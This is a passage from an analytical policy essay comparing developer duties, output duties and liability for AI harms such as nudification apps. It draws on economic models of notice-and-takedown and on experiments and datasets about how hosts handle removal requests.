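People who want duties on the developer often argue from irreversible harm. A complaint procedure is little use if the first bad output is a working recipe for a pathogen. *Mapping AI Policy* quotes Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, who believe that regulation should "proactively prevent harms from unsafe architectures". Amodei's proposal to let governments block risky training runs follows similar reasoning.

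Google, the company best known for "outputs, not inputs", supports a capability duty where the possible damage is large enough. It suggests that a private regulator, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, set standards for building, testing and deploying the most capable models. Developers would have independent audits every year and would have to attest before each major release that they had followed their published safety framework. At first, the amount of computation used in training could decide which models are covered. Later, the test would be whether a model can give meaningful help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

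There is also a practical case for starting with the developer, since a security hole in a base model can spread to every product other firms build on it, and one repair at the source may save hundreds later. But the regulator has to decide what counts as safe enough, and developers may learn to pass the required tests without making their models any safer. *Mapping AI Policy* also cites a slogan of the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI safety is not a model property", which means that harm depends on context. The same skill can produce a phishing email or an honest advertisement, and nobody can tell which by looking at the model.

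The primer warns that rules become blunter further upstream, but by "upstream" it means chips, cloud computing and data suppliers. It groups model developers, the fourth of its seven stages, with the downstream actors. The warning therefore applies to a rule on what data suppliers may provide, but much less to a rule that makes a developer test its finished model.

Downstream firms often cannot inspect the models they buy. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Alex Engler, 2022) describes a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model and can reach that model only over the internet. The company cannot take the model apart, and thorough testing is expensive because it pays for each use. For uses such as hiring, medicine and finance, Engler would require developers to give their customers the model itself, with documentation, and then make the customers fully responsible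 for the result.

Engler rejected safety rules for general models because no developer can make one model fair and reliable in every possible use. The EU later adopted a small part of his idea in Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models. It doesn't require them to share the parameters. Developers have commercial reasons not to share them, and each additional copy could leak.

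Engler admitted that his plan would do nothing for people like the colleague. He believed no model-level measure can prevent fake pornography, because users can adapt any image generator with a few photos of a person and some pornographic pictures. His plan might even make the problem slightly worse by putting more models into circulation. He would rely on platforms to moderate what people post. Engler did not test his claim that model-level measures cannot prevent fake pornography, but if he is right, a training-time duty would not help against the harm that legislators have been most eager to stop.

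### Rules before harm and liability after it

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules, which apply before anyone gets hurt, with lawsuits afterwards. He named four things that determine which works better:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit;
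- what each system costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of what companies know than regulation does. A developer knows its own model and customers better than any official, and if it has to pay for harm, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. This advantage is smaller with AI because developers are often surprised by their own models.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a filter would cost an app company $100,000 a year and prevent $300,000 of harm to victims over the same period. If every victim sued and won, the company would buy the filter. If only one in five did, it would expect to pay $60,000 in damages and would not buy it. Inability to pay has a similar effect. A company with $50,000 in assets has no reason to buy the filter even if every victim sues, because it cannot lose more than it has.

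Courts could in theory make up for the missing lawsuits by awarding five times the damages, which would bring the expected bill back to $300,000. This would not help against the app company that has only $50,000. And the deterrence research that *Mapping AI Policy* relies on finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. For companies that could not pay, the primer mentions compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds like those for American nuclear accidents.

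Nudification is close to the worst case for liability. Many victims never learn that a picture exists, its maker may be anonymous, and the company behind the app is often small and abroad. When a chatbot libels a local businessman, the case looks more like those that courts routinely handle, because he can find out what the chatbot wrote and the company can afford to pay him.

A complaint duty weakens the incentive to prevent harm even more than ordinary liability does. An ordinary defendant may have to pay for the first injury. A company that is liable only after notice pays nothing for the first injury, or for any later one that nobody reports, and it can avoid paying for the rest by acting on complaints. Handling complaints costs money, so the company has some reason to keep their number down, but that cost has very little to do with how badly a woman was harmed by a picture of her.

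In the mathematical model in Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own. Regulators lack information, and liability is a weaker deterrent because some wrongdoers are never sued or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. A minimum standard can reach firms that lawsuits would miss, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a firm with an unusually dangerous product a reason to exceed the minimum. The model was designed for accidents, whereas a man who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a colleague acts deliberately. The reasoning still applies to the company that supplied the app, which did not intend that particular image but could have made it harder to produce.

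### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawyers often ask instead who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, used this idea to argue for strict liability, under which a defendant pays whether or not it was careless. They were arguing against the Learned Hand test, under which a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could have been expected to prevent, and finds the defendant negligent if the precaution would have cost less. Hirschoff and Calabresi would have the court decide which party is in the best position to make that comparison, and leave the comparison to that party. For AI, this would spare a judge from deciding how good an image filter ought to be, a question the EU's nudification ban leaves vague.

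The man in the example can avoid the harm at no expense by leaving his colleague alone. *Mapping AI Policy* therefore suggests holding the user responsible for deliberate misuse, and developers and deployers responsible when a system fails unpredictably, for example by inventing facts. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, it suggests joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one of the companies involved.

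But a user is a cheap avoider only if he can be found and expects to be. Often he can't be, and then the choice is among companies. On a hosted service, the operator sees both the request and the picture, and one filter covers all its customers. A social network sees the picture later, among millions of others, and may have no way to know whether the woman consented. With an open-weight model, that leaves the developer, who can act before publishing it. The cheapest avoider therefore depends on how the developer released the model, and a law that puts the duty on the same party in every case will sometimes put it on the wrong one.

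People may disagree about who should bear the duty even in a single case. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. Choosing among these measures requires experiments to determine what each costs and how much harm it prevents.

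### Why liability on notice favours removal

A host that receives a complaint also weighs costs, but only its own. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is valid. Let *L* be what the host loses if the complaint is valid and the item stays up, and *b* what it gains by keeping the item. Leaving it up costs the host *pL* on average, so it will remove the item when

*pL* > *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b* / *L*.

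Under American copyright law, statutory damages usually start at $750 per work. If a home video earns its host one dollar, the host will remove it when the chance that a complaint about it is valid exceeds 1/750, or 0.13%. A host that believed 499 out of 500 complaints were invalid would still delete all 500 videos.

If half of all complaints are valid, reviewing a complaint lets the host keep a harmless video half the time. A harmless video is worth $1 to the host, so each review is worth 50 cents on average. If a review costs more than that, the host does better to delete the video without one.

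The threshold is so low partly because the host ignores what the video is worth to anyone else. If the video is worth $200 to the woman who made it and its viewers, a host that counted that value would remove it only if the chance of a valid complaint was above 27%.

The law could change the calculation by making wrongful removal expensive. If the host has to pay *w* each time it removes something lawful, removal costs it (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and the condition becomes

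*p* > (*b* + *w*) / (*L* + *w*).

With *w* at $100, the threshold rises from 0.13% to about 12%. With *w* at $750, the same as *L*, it is almost exactly 50%, and the host has to judge whether the complaint is more likely right than wrong. Section 512 and the Take It Down Act both lower the threshold by protecting good-faith removal, which keeps *w* near zero apart from some annoyed customers. A counter-notice costs the host very little. A penalty for false complaints may discourage bad complaints and so raise the average *p*, but it doesn't change the host's threshold.

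*L* is an average, because not everyone whose valid complaint the host ignores will sue. If one in a hundred did, *L* would be $7.50 and the threshold 13%. If one in a thousand did, *L* would be 75 cents, less than the dollar the host earns, and the host would keep even a video it knew to be infringing. Legal fees raise *L*, while the Supreme Court's decision in the Cox case lowered it for internet providers. Such a system can therefore produce over-removal in one decade and under-removal in the next, even if hosts judge complaints equally well in both. The inequality predicts which way hosts will err, but measuring how often they do requires counting real notices.

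Output duties can have the same bias. If an AI company had to pay for each unlawful answer, it would block every answer whose chance of being unlawful was above *b* / *L*, which is a low threshold because the company earns very little from any single answer. The EU ban partly avoids this bias because compliance depends on a company's safeguards rather than on each picture, although its vague standard weakens this effect. A safe harbor that depended on complaints would give AI developers the same incentives as hosts, and a developer with no single file to delete might respond to one complaint by blocking a whole subject.

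### When one company builds on another's model

A duty on one company can also change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled this as a game between two firms. A developer first builds a general model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model, perhaps into a chatbot for hospitals, and can add safety but not reduce it. Before either firm acts, a regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

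Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of safety and the firms split this equally, so each receives 1 per unit. Adding *x* units of safety costs a firm 0.5*x*², so the first unit costs 0.5 and the second 1.5. In the notation of Laufer and colleagues, revenue is *r* = 2, the developer's share is δ = 0.5, and both cost coefficients are 0.5.

Without regulation, the developer supplies one unit of safety and the specialist adds another, because any more would cost either firm more than it brings in. The product therefore has a safety of 2, and each firm receives 2, spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5.

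Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current safety of 2. The developer can work out how the specialist will respond. If the developer supplies nothing, the specialist would prefer to stop at 1 but must go on to 1.6. That costs the specialist 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28. Its share of the revenue is 1.6, so it keeps 0.32, which is still better than giving up. The developer also receives 1.6 and has spent nothing. Because 1.6 is more than the 1.5 it earned before, the developer supplies nothing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A second floor, of 1 for the developer, removes this option and restores safety to 2.

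| Floors | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Developer 1, specialist 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Developer 1.1, specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |

With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, the floor makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for nearly all of the improvement and, at 2.5, makes no profit. Howard feared that duties on developers would crush small firms, but in this game the small firm does worst when the law exempts the developer.

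In the last row of the table, moderate safety floors on both firms make the product safer and both firms richer. The firms would not reach this outcome without regulation. Each unit of safety that one firm adds also earns money for the other, so both would gain by promising to add a little more. But once the developer has invested, the specialist can save money by breaking its promise. Regulation makes the promise reliable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

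The example fixes the revenue split at one half, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over the split after they learn the rules and before they build anything. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist alone will backfire under any fixed split that gives both firms something, if costs have this quadratic form. The range of such floors is wider when the developer has the larger share. With bargaining, their proof is a single case in which safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. This shows that the effect can survive bargaining, but not that it is large. They also solved 49,686 games by computer in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and again found backfiring when the floor was just below the level the firms would have reached without regulation.

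All of this is theory, with no data from real companies, and it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. A hospital might, but the customers of an undressing app are paying for the harm itself. The proof also doesn't cover developers who earn nothing from what others build with their models, as when someone gives away an open-weight model. The warning applies best when a company, such as a medical software firm, rents a model and a regulator sets a weak standard for that company alone.

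This example applies only indirectly to the choice between training and output inside one company. If a single firm did both jobs and kept all the revenue, it would add 2 units of safety at each stage, for a total of 4, and a floor of 1.6 on the finished product would change nothing. It would have no other firm to pass the work to. Under a law that regulated only outputs, it might still spend its money on filters instead of training, but it would do so because filters were the cheaper way to comply.

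## Experiments that sent test complaints to hosts

Economic theory predicts that a host will delete too much if ignoring a complaint is riskier than obeying it. Since 2003, several researchers have tested this by posting material themselves and then complaining about it under a false name. Because they wrote the complaint, they know whether it is valid, which is often hard to establish for a real notice. They can also change one detail, such as the legal ground, and see whether the host responds differently.

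### False claims to old books

In 2003, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung of Oxford University posted a chapter defending press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) with one British and one American internet provider. The book's copyright had expired long before. The researchers then complained from an anonymous Hotmail address on behalf of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation".

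Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British company took the chapter down almost immediately, while the American company replied with detailed questions. It asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, including one under penalty of perjury, and the researchers went no further. According to *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, an entry in the online research catalogue Copyright Evidence, they blamed the British company's haste on the lack of a standard procedure in Europe. They may be right, but the test covered only one company in each country, so it can't separate the effect of the law from the habits of the two firms. Erickson and Kretschmer overstate the result in their 2021 review of takedown research, writing that hosts removed the material "in nearly all cases", when only one of the two did.

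Nas (2004) ran a larger version, *The Multatuli Project*, for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, testing ten Dutch providers. The text was an 1871 political fable by Multatuli, the pen name of Eduard Douwes Dekker, who died in 1887. Its first line gave the date, and it ended with a statement that the work was in the public domain. An invented legal adviser to an invented "E.D. Dekkers society" claimed the copyright, again from a Hotmail address.

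| Provider | Response to the false claim | Removed the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Yourhosting | Acted within three hours and waived its usual demand for written proof | Yes |
| Tiscali | Replaced the page with a notice after one day | Yes |
| Wanadoo | Warned the customer, forgot about it, and acted on a second complaint | Yes |
| Active 24 | Lost the first complaint; after the second, asked the customer to show permission | Yes |
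| iFast | Sent the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth to the complainant, then acted after a legal threat | Yes |
| Planet Internet | Sent the complainant a questionnaire, then told the customer to remove the text | Yes |
| Demon | Sent a similar questionnaire, then gave the customer a similar warning | Yes |
| UPC | Refused because it could not verify who the complainant was | No |
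| XS4ALL | Had a lawyer reply that the copyright had expired | No |
| Freeler | Never dealt with the complaint | No |

Seven of the ten providers removed a text that anyone was free to publish. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page. UPC based its decision on who sent the complaint rather than what it claimed, and Freeler ignored the complaint, as it presumably would have ignored a genuine one. Because Nas sent no valid complaints, her test measures only over-removal, and a host that neglects complaints scores the same as one that reviews them carefully.

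The questionnaires are the most discouraging part of the Dutch results because they look like a safeguard. Three providers asked the complainant to identify himself, describe the infringement and supply any proof. Nas gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and repeated the claim, and two of the three accepted this. Nas reports that the Oxford researchers thought the American company in the Mill test might also have given in if they had made the false declaration, since they saw no sign that anyone there had looked at the page. Such forms do little to check whether a complaint is true, although requiring a statement under penalty of perjury gives a dishonest complainant some reason to hesitate.

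The Dutch test was designed so that the customers never answered their providers. Active 24 had told the complainant to go to the police or a court if the customer claimed to have permission, so a one-line reply might have kept that page online. The 70% removal rate therefore probably overstates how often false claims would succeed against customers who answer, though it may be about right for old pages whose owners no longer maintain them. Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still sat on its advisory board, but she reports treating it like the other providers and reproduces its lawyer's letter.

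### Vague complaints in India

Copyright complaints are fairly easy to judge, because a host can look up when an author died. India's rules of April 2011 covered most other kinds of unlawful content, including material that was "disparaging" or "grossly harmful", terms that no statute defined. A host had 36 hours to act on a complaint. The rules gave the material's author no right to a hearing and no way to get it restored.

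In *Intermediary Liability in India*, a study for the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies. Three were hosts, two were search engines or similar tools, and two were both. Six of the seven removed more than they should have.

*Kapil Sibal to Sterilise Net but Undercover Sting Shows 6 of 7* (Ganz, 2011) describes complaints to two news websites about one reader's comment on the campaign for a separate state of Telangana. The complaints called the comment hateful and defamatory but offered no evidence. One site deleted two comments. The other deleted all 15 comments under the article within 72 hours, including those of readers who had nothing to do with the dispute, because clearing the page was quicker than reading it. Only a shopping site refused outright, when Dara asked it to remove an advertisement for nappies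 on the ground that they might give babies a rash.

Some complaints were less plainly false than the claim to Multatuli's fable. Dara asked one search engine to drop three links that appeared in a search for "online gambling", and the rules did prohibit content "relating or encouraging money laundering or gambling". A search engine that complied may have read the rules correctly, in which case the fault lay in the rules. Dara also varied the flaws from one notice to the next, and with only seven companies, it is hard to tell which flaw a company missed and which it would have caught. He did not name the companies or disclose how he chose them, so nobody else can check the sample. Google, which has an interest in how the law treats search engines and hosts, funded the fellowship that paid for the work.

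### Valid and invalid complaints in Israel

Perel and Elkin-Koren corrected the main fault in these designs by testing for both kinds of error. In 2013 they uploaded pairs of clips made for the test to Israeli websites. For example, one clip combined harmless footage with copyrighted music, and the other had the footage alone. A site responding to the infringement would remove only the first clip, so removing both shows that it is responding to the complaint. The researchers tracked each clip from upload to removal. A university ethics committee approved the experiment, and the researchers told the sites about it afterwards.

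Half of the video sites removed infringing clips after a notice, but only 12.5% of the image sites removed infringing pictures, according to Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*. Some sites also took down lawful material on request, so both under-removal and over-removal occurred in one small country under the same law. Only 25% of video sites and 10% of image sites filtered material at upload. All the video sites told uploaders about a removal, compared with 11% of the image sites.

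These percentages look more precise than they are. One site out of eight would be 12.5%, and one out of nine would be 11%, so a single company could have changed the results for image sites considerably. The large gap between video and image sites is harder to dismiss, and it counts against any theory that the law alone determines how hosts behave.

### The same nude pictures, reported in two ways

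The colleague in the nudification example has the opposite worry, that a host will ignore a true complaint. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They used AI to make five pictures of topless women, and ran facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

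The researchers then reported the posts of five accounts under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. In a short message, the supposed victim said that the photo was of them, that they did not consent, and asked for it to be removed. The researchers reported the posts of the other five accounts as copyright infringement, with the supposed victim claiming to own the photo.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
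|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 | No removals |
| Accounts penalised | 5 of 5, with temporary suspensions | 0 of 5 |

The pictures were identical in the two groups, so neither their content nor the harm they might do can explain the difference. Public attention can't explain it either, since the posts averaged eight views. X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of such an image, but X did not even notify the accounts that it had received a report.

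The successful complaints may not have been valid. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so perhaps nobody owned the copyright in these pictures. The complainants were fictional, and the researchers had picked their addresses at random. X accepted all 25 claims. In a trial run, it had responded to a brief copyright message by asking for more information, and the researchers succeeded once they added the standard legal statements, including the one about perjury. X therefore made the same mistake as the Dutch providers when it handled the copyright complaints, but it ignored reports of a much more serious wrong sent through the other form.

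The copyright route also works poorly for real victims, even those who own the original photo. X forwards the complaint, including the victim's full name and street address, to the person who posted the picture. When the researchers reported one copy of a picture in a trial run, X left the duplicates online, even those on the same account.

#### How firm the result is

X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled the reports in batches. If so, the comparison is closer to five decisions against five than to 25 against 25. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the result. If five of the ten batches would have been removed whichever way they were reported, the chance that all five would be in the copyright group is 1 in 252.

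A more serious doubt is that X's nudity form asked for official identification, while its copyright form did not. Li and colleagues list this requirement but do not explain how the fictitious women in their test could meet it. If X discarded the nudity reports because they lacked valid identification, the same result might not apply to a real victim with a passport. The requirement would still be strange, since X accepted copyright claims made under a false name and address. The copyright reports were also submitted about a week later and contained more text, but neither difference seems large enough to explain why X removed all the images reported for copyright and none of those reported for nudity.

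Qiwei Li, the lead author, credits the law: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li told the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). This fits the facts well. X could lose its safe harbor by ignoring a copyright notice, while in 2024 no federal law made it remove a nude picture. X may instead have found consent hard to judge, since it allows consensual adult nudity, but ownership was just as hard to judge from the complaint, and X acted on the copyright complaints without establishing it. X may also have been better organised for copyright, since it received more than 150,000 such notices a year. The law would then be an indirect cause, because a company builds a department for complaints that are risky to ignore.

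A legal duty does not always produce this kind of pressure. The Israeli image sites mostly ignored valid copyright notices, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to sue. Hosts respond to the consequences they expect, which depend on enforcement as well as the text of the law. The severity of the harm seems to have mattered much less. Hosts removed a harmless fable and a chapter of Mill, while 25 nude pictures stayed up. However, only the X audit held the picture constant, and no experiment here varied severity while keeping the legal threat the same. X might still act faster on a report of something worse.

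#### After the Take It Down Act

The audit took place before platforms had to remove intimate images within 48 hours, so its finding of zero removals for nudity reports is not current. If legal pressure caused the difference, platforms should now treat nudity reports roughly as they treated copyright reports in 2024. Repeating the audit under the new law would test this, particularly if the researchers also sent false reports about pictures whose subjects had agreed to publication. Hindi reports that Li thinks the law could speed up removal but worries about "collateral damage". The earlier experiments support that worry, because hosts under legal pressure rarely examined the claim.

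An AI company's reporting form could be as useless as X's nudity form was if the law attached no penalty to ignoring it.

### Making hosts pay for wrongful removals

Nas wanted customers to have at least three working days to reply and hosts to be penalised for wrongly removing material. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2018) tested a related idea in a laboratory, where participants played hosts and creators whose work might be removed. According to Erickson and Kretschmer's summary, hosts in the ordinary version of the game removed too much and creators tended not to object.

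The alternative added an independent body to settle disputes. A creator had to put down a deposit to challenge a removal. If the challenge succeeded, the creator got the deposit back and the host paid for the procedure.

The deposit is meant to discourage hopeless challenges. Suppose it is $50 and the creator values her video at $20. With a 90% chance of winning, her average gain is $18 and her average loss is $5, so objecting is worthwhile. A pirate with a 10% chance would gain $2 on average and lose $45, so he doesn't object. But a creator with a 60% chance doesn't object either, because her average gain of $12 is less than her average loss of $20. A large deposit therefore deters some people who are probably in the right.

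The host's payment makes careless removal expensive, but only if people object. In the earlier example of the one-dollar video, a $100 charge for every wrongful removal raised the threshold to about 12%. If only one in ten wronged creators objects, the expected charge falls to $10 per wrongful removal and the threshold to about 1.4%.

As Fiala and Husovec had hoped, hosts in the game made fewer mistakes and had less reason to remove everything, more creators took part, and creators earned more overall. The number of correctly judged cases rose significantly, according to a survey of takedown research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Laboratory games like this are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, since the stakes are small and the players are not companies with legal departments. The experimenters also knew the right answer in every case. A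 real arbitrator would have to find out whether a woman had consented to a picture, and would sometimes get it wrong.

Evidence is mixed on how reluctant people are to object outside the laboratory. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a 2019 survey by Jon Penney in which only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. Women were less willing than men. But in a French government survey published in 2020, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. People may be more likely to object over their own video than a hypothetical one, or French platforms may have made objecting easier.

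The scheme charges a host for removing too much but not for removing too little, so it would have done nothing about X's failure to act on the nudity reports. A matching right for complainants, with the host paying whenever it wrongly refused a removal, would cover that case, but a victim should not have to pay a deposit before anyone looks at her complaint.

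## Counts of real removal requests

Test complaints show how a host responds to a bad notice, but not how many of the notices it receives are bad. Researchers have estimated that number by reading samples of real notices. Most of the samples come from Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects, to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the removal requests they receive.

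Researchers studying real notices don't know in advance which ones are valid. They have to judge from the notice and the page it targets, which may have changed or disappeared. These studies therefore count questionable notices, meaning those whose validity is doubtful on their face, rather than proven mistakes.

### The first few hundred notices

For *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006), Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices the archive had collected between January 2002 and August 2005. They had serious doubts about the copyright claim in 31% of them. Some senders objected to copying that may have been fair use, an American exception that lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Others claimed copyright in material that it protects weakly or not at all. Nearly 10% of the notices left out something section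 512 requires. Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, had expected more, because in his experience very few senders followed the rules. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, puts the share of notices with either kind of fault at 37%.

Urban and Quilter also found that 57% of the requests to remove links from Google's search results came from businesses complaining about competitors. Such complaints can be valid. The blog Copyrights and Campaigns (2009) pointed out that the news site Techdirt had wrongly applied the 57% figure to every notice Google received.

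At that time, people wrote most notices individually. Copyright owners or their lawyers sent 98.5% of the search notices, and the film and music industries accounted for only 3%. Goldman thought the collection was too skewed to support firm conclusions about policy. The collection also describes a system that hardly exists any more at the largest companies.

### A sample from 108 million requests

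For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield obtained the unredacted notices that Lumen held for May to October 2013. The 288,675 notices contained 108,331,663 separate requests, because one notice can list hundreds of links. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, examined each one by hand.

About 99.8% of the requests in the archive were for Google to remove a link from its web search, which makes a page harder to find but leaves it online. Agents working for copyright owners sent 91.8% of the requests in the sample, almost certainly with software that searches for copies and fills in the form. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent and file-search sites, which people often use for piracy.

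For each request, the reviewers compared the material at the link with the work named in the notice. They checked whether the sender had given enough information to find both, whether the copying might be fair use, and whether the complaint was about copyright at all. If they couldn't tell, they assumed the sender was right. They often had to make this assumption, since in 26% of cases they could no longer examine the material, usually because the page was gone.

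They found at least one fault in 28.4% of the requests.

| Fault | Share of requests | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Material hard to locate | 10.6% | A link to a page of search results that lists many works |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | A remix, mashup or cover version |
| No identifiable copyrighted work | 4.6% | A link to a company's homepage, without a title |
| Material does not match the work | 4.2% | The film *The House of Usher*, reported as music by the singer Usher |
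| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | A trademark dispute |

The shares add up to more than 28.4% because some requests had several faults.

Many of the mismatches seem to come from software that matched words without regard to their meaning. The British record industry's association reported an episode of the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother* because its title, "A Change of Heart", resembled that of a song. An agent for HBO, trying to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, reported page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent". Some senders also reported file-sharing sites that had shut down long before. The enforcement company MarkMonitor sent more than 57,000 of these requests, but they did little harm because there was nothing left to remove.

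Given the sample size, the 95% range for the 4.2% figure is about 3.3% to 5.1%, or roughly 3.6 million to 5.5 million mismatched requests in six months. Urban and colleagues give a wider range of 2 million to 7 million because they apply the same margin of error to every percentage. The peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (2017), reports a slightly higher share of questionable requests, at 31%.

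#### What Google did with them

According to Seng, Google reported removing 97.5% of the links it received complaints about in 2011 and 2012, and more than 98% in 2015. If the rate was also 97.5% in 2013, Google refused 2.5% of requests. Even if all of those were among the 28.4% of requests that were questionable, Google would have granted the other 25.9%, which is at least nine in ten of the questionable requests.

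By the same subtraction, Google removed about 1.8 million links in six months (1.7% of all requests) that had nothing to do with the work in the notice. This is a minimum, because Google surely refused some requests for other reasons.

In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Joe Karaganis said Google "probably over removes content" and that most companies do the same because rejecting a valid notice can be so expensive. *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) found that 97.5% was at the low end for companies that receive many automated notices. Both fit the earlier prediction that a host will delete material even when it thinks a complaint is probably invalid.

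### Image search and its most persistent sender

Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search because they expected to find photographers and other people without an enforcement company acting for them. The sample included many individuals and small businesses, but one woman in Sweden, whom they call Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the requests.

Miller was in a long online dispute about modelling photographs of her. Nearly all her requests concerned forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, not copies of anything she owned. The researchers therefore marked all of them as questionable, which raised the share of questionable requests in the sample from 36.8% to 70.2%.

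Among the other senders' requests, 15.1% raised doubts about whether the complaint belonged in the copyright system, and 11.6% may have concerned fair use, more than half of these on news sites. In 6.1%, the sender was the person in the photograph, who usually does not own the copyright. Senders often had no right under copyright law to demand removal, but only 2.9% of the requests had trouble identifying the material, far fewer than in the web-search sample.

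Some of these senders, like the colleague in the nudification example, wanted a picture of themselves taken down to protect their privacy. Their notices are questionable only under copyright law, so the 36.8% includes some people with a real grievance who used the wrong form.

Mistakes in this sample were also more likely to affect ordinary people's speech. Excluding Miller, about a quarter of the requests concerned social media and another 15.6% personal websites or blogs. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders are worse on average than software. He thinks the trouble with automation is that it produces too many requests for anyone to look at.

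### How well the figures stand up

Defenders of copyright owners criticized the 2016 study as soon as it appeared. IPWatchdog (2016) called its assessment "extremely incomplete and skewed". The most detailed reply, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, makes several objections that readers can check against the study's numbers.

Google received 99.4% of the notices in the sample, and Urban and colleagues warn against extending the results to other recipients. They tried to fill part of this gap by interviewing a wider range of companies.

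Other companies' reports suggest that Google's removal rate is typical of search engines but not of social networks. Microsoft's Bing removed 99.77% of reported links in the second half of 2018, while Twitter's rate was 74.0% in the second half of 2015, according to Seng. Van der Sar writes in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 55% of the items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026. One possible reason is that social networks risk annoying their users when they remove material, while a search engine has no contract with the sites it lists and no duty under section 512 to tell them about a removal. A low removal rate can also mean that the notices were worse, or that users had already deleted the material.

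The critics also object that "questionable" does not mean wrong, and the Nova Southeastern University author would treat most remixes and cover versions as infringing. Courts do disagree about fair use, and the reviewers did not do a full legal analysis. But even if none of the possible fair-use cases were fair use, at least 21.1% of the requests would still be questionable. Excluding the vague links too would leave at least 10.5%. A link to a page of results on a pirate site is sloppy, but the page may well list an infringing copy. The clearest errors are the mismatches, so the share of requests that were plainly wrong is closer to 4% than to 28%.

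The 4.2% mismatch rate may be too low, because reviewers had little chance of spotting a mismatch on a page that no longer existed. If all the mismatches came from the 74% of cases in which reviewers could examine the material, the rate among those cases was about 5.7%.

Two of the other objections are weaker. The Nova Southeastern University author sees a conflict between nearly 30% of notices being bad and Google's 97% compliance rate, but the first figure describes the notices people sent and the second describes Google's response. He also thinks the researchers should have drawn a new image sample when they found that one woman's requests dominated it. A new random sample would have included her requests too, since she sent a large share of the total. Reporting the results both with and without her requests was the better solution.

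Google helped pay for the study, and the study's recommendations suited Google. The researchers say that neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, saw any results before publication, and they offered their coded data to anyone who asked. The wider research on removal is imbalanced too. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society observed that many of the studies came from academics and advocates concerned with free expression, and it hoped for more data from copyright owners and victims of defamation.

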